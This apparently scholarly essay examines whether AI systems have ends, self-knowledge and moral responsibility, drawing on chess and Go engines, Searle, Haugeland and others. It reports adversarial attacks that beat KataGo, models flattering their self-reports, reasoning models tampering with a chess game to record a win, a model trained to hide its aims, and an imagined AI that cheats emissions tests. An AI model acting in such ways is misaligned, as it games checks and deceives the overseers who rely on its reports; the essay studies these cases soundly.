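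The only state left from before the answer is roughly a prediction of the next word. Unlike a prediction that one will sneeze, a language model's prediction of its next word also produces the word, which is close to Velleman's idea of an intention as an expectation that makes itself true. But the model has no obvious equivalent of the wish to understand oneself, which gives the expectation its force in Velleman's theory. The model also did not know its reason. The injection led it to classify the word as intended, but it then gave an explanation that had nothing to do with the injection, like the people who gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen.

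### Predicting one's own behaviour

An agent with the general capacity that defenders attribute to people should be able to say what it would do in ordinary situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this ability across nine evaluations and 12 model entries, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. They measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer under pushback from a user when the questions covered different subjects. Then they asked the model to predict these rates. For comparison, they also asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between conditions perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they did not track them at all.

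| What the model saw | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Removing the model from the question did not make the predictions less accurate. When the models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' self-predictions was a better guide to a given model's behaviour, at 0.35, than its own self-prediction. Giving a model its own track record helped somewhat, but another model given the same record did better. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that outsiders gave the same explanations as participants. The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a theory of how AI assistants behave.

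Blandfort and Pawar suggest that how often a model gives in to users is a pattern across many runs of the network and is not represented in any single run, so there may be no representation for the model to use. In that case, its poor predictions reflect a missing representation rather than a failure to report one. This may also be why Betley's models did better. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can leave a single state that is present in every run, whereas ordinary training for thousands of purposes need not. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at some narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before.

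Models' self-reports are also part of the problem. On questions about harmful behaviour, models gave lower estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they saw only a description. In one evaluation they denied that they would ever misbehave, although their answers about agents in general still reflected which situations were riskier. This makes it difficult to find out whether a model endorses an end, because a statement that it stands behind its values is another self-report, and the kind most likely to be flattering. Giving a model a real opportunity to change one of its ends, and seeing whether it does, would provide better evidence.

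Anthropic has tried to learn about a model's internal states without asking the model. Its natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, use one copy of a model to turn an activation into an English description and a second copy to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a description can identify a state without being right about what the state does. In one test, the description said that the model would be rewarded for even numbers. Anthropic's researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised", converted the difference into activations, and found that the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence of what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the choices would also have changed if the state were a representation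 of the instructions or merely a disposition toward certain outputs. The experiment does show that the state affects the choice, which we don't learn from asking the model.

### Engines, which explain nothing

A chess engine such as Stockfish prints a move, a score and the expected line of play, but it does not explain why it chose the move. The line is in one way more trustworthy than Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers, because it comes directly from the search that chose the move. But the line describes only the game, so to learn why the engine made a move, we have to work out from the line what the move achieves. Adding a language model to put this into words would not change much, since the model would be interpreting the moves from outside, as a commentator does.

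An engine tracks facts about itself, such as how deeply it has searched and how much time it has left, and uses them to decide when to stop. We could say that it knows, to a very small degree, what it is doing. But it has no similar information about why it is doing it. A minimax engine does not represent its instruction to take the highest score, so it has no hidden reason that a better interface could reveal.

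Zhang and Varshney describe a sailor who hauls on a rope in a storm without knowing the captain's plan. He still acts intentionally, because he can explain what he is doing as part of what the crew is doing and defer to the captain for the rest. He knows that he is hauling a rope and that somebody has a reason for it. Stockfish can't defer to its programmers in this way, because nothing in it represents them or their reasons. The cat can't defer to anyone either, and it explains itself no better than Stockfish does. So if the cat intends to catch the bird and Stockfish does not intend to win, the difference must be something other than the ability to explain oneself.

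## Whether pursuing an end requires understanding it

That difference may be understanding. The cat seems to know, in its own way, what a bird is and what it is to catch one, while many people would say that Stockfish doesn't understand what chess is. But an engine could understand or fail to understand several different things, and they are easy to confuse.

In chess, a person can understand the position, the game or the point of winning, and can understand one without another. Someone who understands the position can see that the black king is exposed, or that a pawn will fall in a few moves. Someone who understands the game knows what makes a move legal or a position checkmate, and that both depend on the rules. Someone who understands the point of winning knows why a person would want to win, and when winning matters less than something else. A beginner who learned the rules an hour ago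 understands the game but hardly any positions. A toddler who cheers when her grandfather wins has some idea of the point but doesn't understand the game. A father who programs an engine to play against his daughter hopes the engine loses, because he understands that winning matters less here than something else.

### The Chinese room and its chess version

The best-known argument that programs understand nothing is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, although this was not stated in the story.

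Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that they read as excellent answers to questions about a story. He does everything a computer running such a program does, without understanding a word of the Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, whether a person or a machine runs it. He added that the computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial understanding he has of German.

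Alan Turing described a chess precursor to Searle's Chinese Room argument in 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. His "paper machine" was a chess program written as instructions for a human operator who need not know how to play. Searle produced his own chess version in a 1999 review for The New York Review of Books. A man who cannot play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions. He looks up responses in a rule book, passes back other symbols, and wins. Searle argued that the man understands nothing about chess and that Deep Blue didn't either, since its symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. He wrote that Kasparov was "quite literally, playing chess" and that nothing remotely like that happened inside the machine.

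For some chess endings, people can build the Chinese room. Van Emden and Vellino point out in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that Clarke reported a complete table for king and pawn against king in 1977, with 98,304 entries. That number is 24 squares for the pawn, since half the board mirrors the other half, times 64 for each king. Anyone who can look up a number in a telephone directory could use the table to play the ending perfectly.

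A table for conversation, by contrast, would need to cover 1,024⁵⁰, or 2⁵⁰⁰, possible inputs, assuming a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 50 words of context. Van Emden and Vellino divide this by four because language is redundant, which still leaves far more inputs than there are particles in the universe. They should have allowed for much more redundancy. If text compresses to a quarter of its length, as they assume, only about 2¹²⁵ inputs remain, or 4 × 10³⁷. That is still too many for any library, but this is not a serious problem for Searle, because his man follows rules instead of looking up finished answers, and Searle never claimed that a person could carry out all the steps.

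Van Emden and Vellino agree with Searle that no thought occurs when a program looks up its moves in a table, but they deny that the same is true of every other program. A program can also play queen against rook by dividing the endgame into smaller tasks, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and searching for moves that accomplish the current task. A person can follow what such a program is doing and why. Searle's argument applies equally to this program and the table, because a man who knew no chess could execute either.

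In Searle's story, the man in the endgame room is not trying to win. He wants to follow the book correctly, and if a misprint made him lose, he would follow it contentedly. Now suppose that the last slip of a game has a red star on it whenever he has won, and that somebody offers him £100 for every star. He still doesn't know that he is playing a game, but he now has an end, and if the stars stopped coming he would look for mistakes in the book. He is pursuing what are in fact wins at chess without understanding the positions, the rules or the appeal of the game. To do this, he needs only a way to tell success from failure and a reason to care which he gets.

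### The systems reply

The most common objection to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book Searle had been reviewing, wrote to The New York Review of Books to defend the systems reply. He said that he understood English, but none of his neurons did. Searle replied that the man in the room has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and that if the man can't do this, neither can the whole computer. The philosopher John Haugeland also rejected Searle's argument. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he told Pagondiotis that of course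 the man, who plays the part of the processor, would not understand Chinese, but nobody had ever suggested that the processor would.

Searle's answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him does, which is not obvious. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain insist that they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet point quite accurately to a light there. Something in them has information that they sincerely say they lack. Searle also argued that a Chinese-speaking subsystem in the man would know only that one squiggle follows another, not that the story was about hamburgers.

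This works better for hamburgers than for chess. Hamburgers exist outside the story, so it is fair to ask what connects the symbols to them. But a bottle top can serve as a bishop, as long as the players move it like one. Consider a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into this square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
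| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. The number game therefore has the same structure as noughts and crosses, and the lookup table for one also plays the other perfectly. Searle would say, correctly, that nothing in the table determines which game it is playing. But a woman who learned only the number game would be in the same position. She would not know that she was also playing noughts and crosses, yet she would certainly be trying to win. So even if an engine's symbols could stand for something else with the same structure, that doesn't show that the engine has no end. To show that, Searle needs his more general claim that a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality.

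### Dennett on really playing chess

In "Higher Games" (MIT Technology Review, 2007), Dennett considered the complaint that what machines do "isn't really playing chess at all", and asked what really playing would be. Many commentators had said that Deep Blue searched by brute force while Kasparov used insight. Dennett replied that, as far as anyone knows, Kasparov's brain is also a search engine, with excellent methods for ignoring unpromising lines. He argued that saying Kasparov uses insight or intuition just means Kasparov doesn't know how the good moves come to him. Dennett granted that Deep Blue got much of its knowledge from its designers, but noted that Kasparov also got his from others, through coaches, books and generations of earlier players.

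This is an effective reply to people who are sure that the two methods are entirely different, but Dennett did not show that they are alike. His evidence is that nobody has described any way for a brain to choose moves other than by computation, and the brain's computations could still be very different from Deep Blue's. The essay also doesn't refute Searle, who never denied that neurons do mechanical work. Searle objected that nothing Deep Blue did amounted to thinking about chess.

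Dennett did allow that computers have one shortcoming, which is that they don't know when to accept a draw. They can't be bored or embarrassed, and offering a draw or resigning is the one decision in which a player has to weigh the game against the rest of life. Programmers can imitate that decision with an arbitrary rule, or the machine's handlers can step in. Allowing this exception amounts to admitting that the engines of the time did not understand the point of winning, even if they understood positions as well as anyone.

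### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Experiments can now help answer whether a chess engine understands positions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in a network trained without human games. For each concept, such as king safety or mobility, they trained probes to predict its value from every block of layers at many stages of training. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the raw position. The raw position already contains everything needed to work out whether a king is safe, so if king safety is easier to predict from the inner layers, the network has already computed part of the answer.

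AlphaZero's development also looked a little like a student's. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces explained most of its evaluations, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run followed much the same course. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes of this kind reveal only correlations and that theirs did not recover the concepts completely. The experiments that altered Leela's activations, by contrast, tested causal effects.

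In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. They looked for directions in the network's activations that accounted for its choice of one line of play over another. They kept a direction only if it contained something absent from the network's activations on human games and another program could learn from examples of it. In one of the resulting positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

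Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. All four found AlphaZero's move more often the second time. Four is a small sample, though few players of that strength are available to recruit.

People can learn from things that understand nothing, so AlphaZero could teach a grandmaster something without understanding it. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories demonstrated a table of about 4 million entries for queen against rook. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, yet two masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried repeatedly and could not beat the table's defence. The table held only positions and moves, so when they wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, they could get no explanation from the program or from Thompson. Walter Browne, a grandmaster, later failed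 as well. He then studied the ending for a few weeks, found ideas that the table did not contain, and won at his second attempt, with no moves to spare before the game would have been a draw.

The better evidence from Schut and colleagues is therefore the earlier step, in which they found the concepts inside the network and used them to choose the positions. Nobody could have done that with Thompson's table, which has no internal state that groups one position with another. AlphaZero's network does group positions, in ways that carry over to new ones, and this is much of what we mean when we say that a player understands what is going on.

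### How amateurs beat superhuman Go engines

Go engines provide the best evidence on the other side. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. Ordinary amateurs can beat their program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at settings that make it stronger than any human.

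In Go, players surround territory, and a group of stones dies when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. A competent human would see the danger many moves ahead. KataGo keeps rating its position as won until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned to use this attack without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games.

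An earlier version of the attack exploited the scoring by leading KataGo, when it played without search, to pass while some of its opponent's dead stones were still on the board. Human players agree to remove such stones before they count, but the researchers used computer rules that leave them on the board, so KataGo lost games that most Go players would say it had won. The ring attack exploits KataGo's misjudgment of the position rather than a difference over what counts as a win.

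KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the ring attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others by training a new attacker against each.

| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on positions built around the known attack | 91 percent |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | 81 percent |
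| A different kind of network, a transformer | 78 percent |

The repairs gave some protection against known attacks. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring.

An engine's losses don't support Searle's claim that a computer's understanding is zero, because he would say the same of an engine that never lost. Strong human players also make terrible mistakes. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz, and nobody concluded that he didn't understand checkmate.

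However, Kramnik would have seen the same mate the next day, anywhere on the board, whereas KataGo trained on thousands of ring-shaped groups and still lost to new ones. It seems to have learned what endangered groups usually look like, but not the general rule that a group of any shape dies once the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. A child who has grasped that rule can apply it to a ring. KataGo's program contains the full rule, since it has to remove captured stones from the board, but the network that evaluates positions doesn't use it properly.

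Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2022. By adding two meaningless stones to the board, they could make KataGo play a losing move in 58 percent of the games they tried, with its search limited to 50 simulations a move. These failures show that an engine's understanding fails in some positions where a person's does not. They don't show that the engine has no understanding of positions, and they are even weaker evidence that it isn't trying to win, since a player can misjudge a position while trying to win.

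### Haugeland on commitment to the rules

Haugeland had a different reason for doubting that an engine aims at winning. His essay collection *Having Thought* (1998) uses chess as a model for how there can be objects to think about at all. As *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains, he distinguished mundane skills, such as recognising a rook, moving it and noticing a check, from constitutive skills. These are abilities to tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards that make it chess.

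Suppose a woman leaves a chess game to fetch coffee and returns to find both of her original bishops on white squares. Her mundane skills let her recognise each bishop and each square correctly, but they don't reveal the problem. The position is impossible because her bishops started on squares of different colours, and a bishop can't legally move to a square of another colour. A chess player would demand to know who had touched the pieces, because she has what Haugeland calls "a resolve not to stand for it". If she shrugged and kept moving the pieces, it is doubtful that she would still be playing chess.

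Applied to engines, the argument runs:

1. A player can aim at winning at chess only if something counts, for that player, as winning at chess.
2. Something counts as a win only because certain standards rule out most of what could happen on a board.
3. The standards do this for a player only if the player is committed to them, and so refuses to carry on as usual when they fail.
4. Computers are not committed to anything.
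5. Therefore no computer aims at winning at chess.

Given the position with the misplaced bishops, Stockfish would still search for the best move. It never makes an illegal move because its program generates only legal ones. A child who moves a knight wrongly, notices and puts it back shows more commitment to the rules than an engine that cannot break them.

Haugeland put the fourth premise more bluntly when he said that computers don't give a damn. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a page of course notes, explains that computers have no sense of a self that experience could enlarge or diminish, as shame and guilt do. The argument doesn't seem to need such a sense of self, since a referee with nothing at stake in a game can insist on the rules more firmly than either player. In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland used the phrase for something closer to the referee's attitude,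 the scientist's concern that theory and observation agree.

He also said there that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a machine cannot refuse its highest-priority program. He considered the reply that a person who refuses out of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile". His words express feeling but give no argument, and the reply deserves a better answer, particularly now that language models often decline instructions because of how their developers trained them.

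*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* also objects that if the standards define the objects, the standards can never turn out to be false. If we discovered that all cats were robots, Haugeland would have to say that there had never been any cats, when we would more naturally say that we had been wrong about cats. Likewise, if rationality defines belief, nobody could have inconsistent beliefs, though nearly everyone does. These are good objections to a general theory of objects, but they don't apply to chess, where a piece that moves like a knight is not a rook.

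The first three premises are therefore most plausible for ends that exist only because of rules. A cat can catch a bird without being committed to any standards, because what counts as catching a bird doesn't depend on a convention. If Haugeland's argument applied to every end, it would imply that cats have none. If it applies only to games, it leaves open whether a chess engine pursues some simpler end that normally coincides with winning, much as the man in the room pursues red stars.

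### Winning without winning at chess

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett remarked that cheating is "literally unthinkable" to a chess computer such as Deep Blue. Nothing it could do or represent would amount to cheating. That is not true of language models that can use a computer. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, found that some reasoning models tampered with the game when told to beat a chess engine.

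Whether those models were trying to win depends on what counts as winning. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that nobody can win a game by cheating, because winning means reaching the goal by the means the rules permit. On this view, a man who moves a piece while his opponent is out of the room isn't trying to win, though he may be trying to get the prize or to make people think he won. He still has an end, and he plans and takes risks to achieve it. Similarly, a model that tampers with a game may be trying to get the computer to record a win. So a system can aim at winning, in the loose sense of getting the result that people call a win, without trying to win at chess.

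The man who collects red stars could do the same. With a red pen, he could draw the stars himself and not know that he had stopped winning at chess. Ignorance would explain his mistake, but it is a much less convincing explanation for a language model, which can recite the rules of chess and explain why changing the position by hand is not a legal way to win. The model may have taken its instructions as a computing puzzle in which any method was allowed. Or it may have understood that it was supposed to play chess and chosen an easier route, like a human cheat. In both cases it understands the game but lacks Haugeland's commitment, the refusal to count as a win anything that the rules exclude.

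### Having an end and having it well specified

These cases suggest that a system can have an end without understanding it. It must be able to distinguish success from failure, and the difference must affect what it does. A chess engine has this in its score for checkmate, and the man in the room gets it from the stars he collects. The man who follows the book with no stars to collect lacks it, so winning is not his end.

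Understanding helps to determine which end a system has. It makes little difference whether the man is after stars or wins as long as the two always occur together, but it matters once he finds the pen. A man who understood chess and cared about it would leave the pen alone, so his end would be winning, with the stars as a sign of it.

A system can pursue a precise end without understanding it if someone else has specified that end. DeepMind's program gave AlphaZero +1 for a win under the rules of chess, and the only way AlphaZero could earn it on the board was to win under those rules. Its end was about as well specified as an end can be, although it had no concept of opponents, tournaments or games. A language model with access to a whole computer isn't restricted in this way. Several results could fit the word "win" in its instructions, and whether it pursues the intended one depends on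 how well it understands what the user meant and whether that understanding guides what it does.

The point of winning is a separate matter because it concerns how much a win is worth. Older versions of Stockfish had a numerical setting called contempt, which determined how much of a disadvantage the engine would accept to avoid a draw. A user might raise it against a weak opponent or when they needed a win. The engine played for a win at any setting, but only the user had reasons for choosing one setting over another.

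A six-year-old who announces that she is going to be a notary has an end she barely understands. When she learns at twelve that notaries spend their days witnessing signatures, she may say that she never wanted to do that and had wanted to be like her mother, or she may still want to be a notary. She was pursuing something all along, but at six there may have been no fact about whether it was becoming a notary or being like her mother.

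## Whether such a system can be morally responsible

A machine can hurt someone while pursuing an end it does not understand. At the Moscow Chess Open in July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces and then grabs his finger as he tries to make a move. Four adults rush in and struggle to free him. He returned the next day and finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

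Sergei Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, spread the blame. He said that the robot had broken the boy's finger and that the boy had hurried instead of giving the robot time to respond. In the fuller statement printed in Tech Newsday's *Chess Robot Breaks Seven-year-old Boy’s Finger In Russia* (2022), he added that the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws. He said that the federation, which had only rented the machine, had "nothing to do with the robot." His deputy thought the boy had probably broken the safety rules and said this was the first such incident in the robot's 15 years of play. According to PC Gamer's *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger*, the parents were reportedly contacting the prosecutor's office.

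When Lazarev said that the robot broke the boy's finger, he did not mean that the robot should have known better, though he seems to have thought that the boy should have.

### Four kinds of responsibility

A storm can be responsible for a power cut just by causing it. Calling a harmful act an agent's own also implies that the act reflects something about what the agent was after. An agent is answerable for an act if we can reasonably ask the agent for its reasons, and liable to blame if resentment, indignation or guilt would be a fitting response. Philosophers such as Gary Watson and David Shoemaker have drawn similar distinctions, though not always with the same boundaries.

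| Kind of responsibility | What it seems to need | A case that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Nothing discussed so far | A tree falls on a car |
| Having the act attributed to one | An end that the act served, and that is one's own | A dog bites a postman to keep him out |
| Being answerable | Also first-person thought, knowledge of one's reasons and some understanding of what one did | A surgeon justifies a painful operation |
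| Being liable to blame | Also an understanding of why the harm matters, the ability to act on it, and no good excuse | |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also separates causation, responsibility and blame, because causing a harm does not establish responsibility for it, and a justification can reduce blame even when responsibility remains.

The table fits deliberate acts better than careless ones. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message was not pursuing any end by hitting the cyclist, but we still blame the driver. According to Malle and colleagues' Path Model of Blame, when an agent did not intend a harm, people ask whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested this model on accidents involving AI. In 84 percent of comparisons, the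 party with more of these grounds for blame received at least as much fault as the other, compared with about 58 percent expected from random reshuffling. A robot with a hand sensor could have prevented the Moscow injury, but it is much less clear that a robot could have had an obligation to prevent it.

### Whether responsibility requires commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be responsible for anything:

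1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which an agent's actions express commitments that it can justify or repudiate.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality (Keshet's term for original intentionality) and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
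5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise explains why we blame a man who deceives someone but not a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. The second relies on the idea that an agent's states must mean something to the agent. Keshet says a thermometer that wrongly shows 22 degrees is malfunctioning but not mistaken.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. At each step a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text, and a program then usually picks one partly at random. Keshet rightly points out that a random pick is not a choice. Tossing a coin would not make a judge any more the author of a verdict. But users can turn the randomness off by always taking the most probable token, and this would not change whether the model has commitments. Sampling therefore gives us no reason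 to attribute agency to a model or to deny it.

Keshet also says that training teaches a model only the statistics of text and does not use the model's own output. This is true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, which, according to Butlin, can give a model goals.

Functionalists, who think that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, will object that statistical selection might be how a commitment works at a lower level, as neurons firing is in us. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, because they care about what happens between input and output, which is why they can deny that Block's conversational lookup table has a mind. The reply therefore does not answer the objection, and finding out whether a model has commitments requires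 looking inside it.

Keshet's better evidence is behaviour. A model may state that people ought to keep their promises and later write a justification for breaking one, without any attempt to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but they usually feel some pressure to give up one claim or explain the difference when somebody points it out. If models never showed anything like that pressure, it would count heavily against their having commitments. That would be a finding about particular models, and it would not follow from the fact that they produce text one token at a time.

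### Free will and implanted values

Free will is often taken as a precondition of responsibility, and List argues that machines could have it. List assumes that an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different things it could do.
- Causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

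In List's example of causal control, someone raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The intention to vote made the difference if the arm would have stayed down without the intention and gone up with it in similar circumstances. No particular pattern of neurons meets both conditions, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised the arm.

The second condition seems to exclude any computer that runs a deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A computer's exact electrical state may determine what it does next, but a description of what the system believes and wants covers many electrical states, which may lead to different actions. More than one action is then possible at the level of agency, which List thinks is the relevant one.

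List nevertheless denies that a chess computer has free will, on the grounds that we can describe it as a function from each position to the next without mentioning choice, so saying that it chooses would over-interpret it. In a footnote, List concedes that if we have to mention the computer's objective function to specify this function, we may not have eliminated choice from the description. We do have to mention it for a strong engine, because there are too many positions to write out. The concession is hard to reconcile with List's denial of free will, though List could still say that an engine's scope for choice is very narrow.

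Meeting all three conditions would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible. It would remove one reason for denying that machines can be responsible, but others would remain. List thinks that great apes probably have free will but largely lack moral cognition, the ability to think about right and wrong.

List's conditions also don't cover how an agent came to want what it wants. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann has become extremely hard-working through years of her own choices. Beth is less hard-working until their dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now acts on her desires, could do otherwise and has as much control as Ann, so she meets List's conditions. Mele thinks she is not autonomous in her new devotion to work, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to shape her own values.

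Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply this to machines in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are not responsible for what they do out of values that somebody implanted by bypassing their control over their own minds.
2. A robot gets its values from its designers in a relevantly similar way.
3. A robot is therefore not responsible for what it does out of those values, even if it has every other capacity that responsibility requires.

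This argument, unlike the argument from conferral, can allow that the end belongs to the robot. Beth's new ambition is certainly not the dean's, since the dean may be lazy.

Beth's case differs from a new robot's because the brainwashers bypassed her existing values and her capacity to revise them. A new robot has neither, and in this it resembles a newborn child. Children get their first values from their genes and parents without choosing them, and we still hold them responsible when they grow up. Defenders can reply that children go on to question what they were taught, and that no parent controls the result as closely as an engineer might. This is a real difference, but it concerns how far a system can later revise its values, and engineers could build systems that revise theirs.

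The analogy with Beth works better for a system altered after it has been in use. When Betley and colleagues trained a finished model to write insecure code, they changed its existing habits. If that model had already been a moral agent, it would have had part of Beth's excuse.

### Self-knowledge and resentment

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that we should understand human freedom through the practice of holding one another responsible, which rests on attitudes such as resentment and indignation. Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, adds that these attitudes presuppose self-knowledge as well as freedom. On this view, we can justifiably resent an action, and hold the agent to account for it, only if the agent knows the beliefs and desires that led to it.

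The philosopher Krista Lawlor objected that when a self-deceived person harms somebody out of spite, we find fault with the spite as well as the self-deception. Bilgrami accepts that people react this way but denies that the reaction is justified. His denial is difficult to accept. Suppose the man who does charity work to outshine his brother humiliates him at a family dinner and sincerely believes he was only joking. On Bilgrami's view, the brother would not be justified in resenting the rivalry behind the joke, so the man escapes blame by failing to notice what everyone else at the table can see. Bilgrami could say that we may blame the man for avoiding the truth, but only if the man knew he was avoiding it.

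If Bilgrami is right, resentment toward a language model is unjustified whenever the model does not know what moved it to act. Marks and colleagues trained a model to hide its aims. Resentment toward that model could be justified only if it was withholding something it knew about itself, and the evidence does not settle whether it was.

Bilgrami also gives a test for commitments. An urge to smoke is a disposition, and if someone never acted on it in suitable conditions, we would doubt that it existed. But a commitment can survive many failures, as long as the person is prepared to accept criticism for them and try to do better. Language models accept criticism readily, and sometimes apologise for correct answers. If a model would have apologised whatever it had done, its apology is not evidence of a commitment. A model that accepted fair criticism, resisted unfair criticism and then changed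 its behaviour would come closer to passing the test.

### The responsibility gap

If machines are not responsible, perhaps nobody is. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems fitting although no person meets the conditions for it. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
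2. Nobody can do this for some machines that keep learning after they leave the factory.
3. Those machines cannot be responsible themselves.
4. For some of the harm they do, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. As Stuart and Kneer summarise the difficulty in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), the owner, user and programmer may not have intended the wrong, known that it would happen, or had any control over the system after its release.

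The robot in Moscow is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Anyone could have predicted that a strong arm reaching over a board might meet a child's hand, and the people who built or ran it could have limited its grip or made it stop when a hand came near. Goal misgeneralisation is a better example. If a delivery robot had learned the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did, and run someone over, its designers might honestly have said they had no idea this could happen. But once Langosco and colleagues published their results, any developer could know that training may produce the wrong goal, so this kind of gap narrows as people learn how such systems fail.

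Alex Leveringhaus replies more generally that people who use an AI system are responsible for what it causes if they knowingly ran the risk. This covers many cases in which nobody foreseen the particular harm, but it applies less clearly when the risk was reasonable. A hospital might test a system thoroughly and use it because it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, and a patient might still die from one of its mistakes. The hospital knowingly took a risk and may owe the family an explanation and help, but it is hard to see what it did wrong. The death may simply be a sad accident, as a death from a well-tested drug would be. Critics who see a responsibility gap here have to explain why blame would be fitting at all.

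Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, try to close the responsibility gap by tracing every harm back to people. They distinguish causal agency, which belongs to anything that makes a difference, from intentional agency, in which an intention starts the chain of causes. They add triadic agency, which a user, a designer and an artefact have together. In the Volkswagen scandal, which came to light in 2015, managers wanted cars that performed well and passed the American emissions test. Engineers wrote software that reduced emissions only when it detected a test, and on the road emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit. The managers, the engineers and the software all contributed to the fraud, but only the people were responsible because only they had intentions.

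Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the test without making the cars more expensive. The AI invents the same trick. They argue that it still has only causal agency, and that we should ask what the managers were thinking when they gave it that goal and whether the people who built it had told it to stay within the law. In their view, human decisions started the chain of events, however long it becomes.

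Even if every causal chain leads back to a human decision, that decision may not have been wrong. An embezzler's parents made decisions without which the theft would not have happened, but we do not blame them for it. Johnson and Verdicchio partly allow for this, because they say that what people are responsible for depends on what they intended or neglected. On that view, we can trace the chain to find out whom to question, but we may find that none of them did anything wrong.

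Their reason for excluding machines is also less secure than it looks. They admit they have no decisive evidence against the view that a computation could be an intention. They rely partly on the purpose of responsibility, which they say is to motivate people to behave well. If a machine changed its behaviour because it expected people to hold it responsible, that purpose would be a reason to include it.

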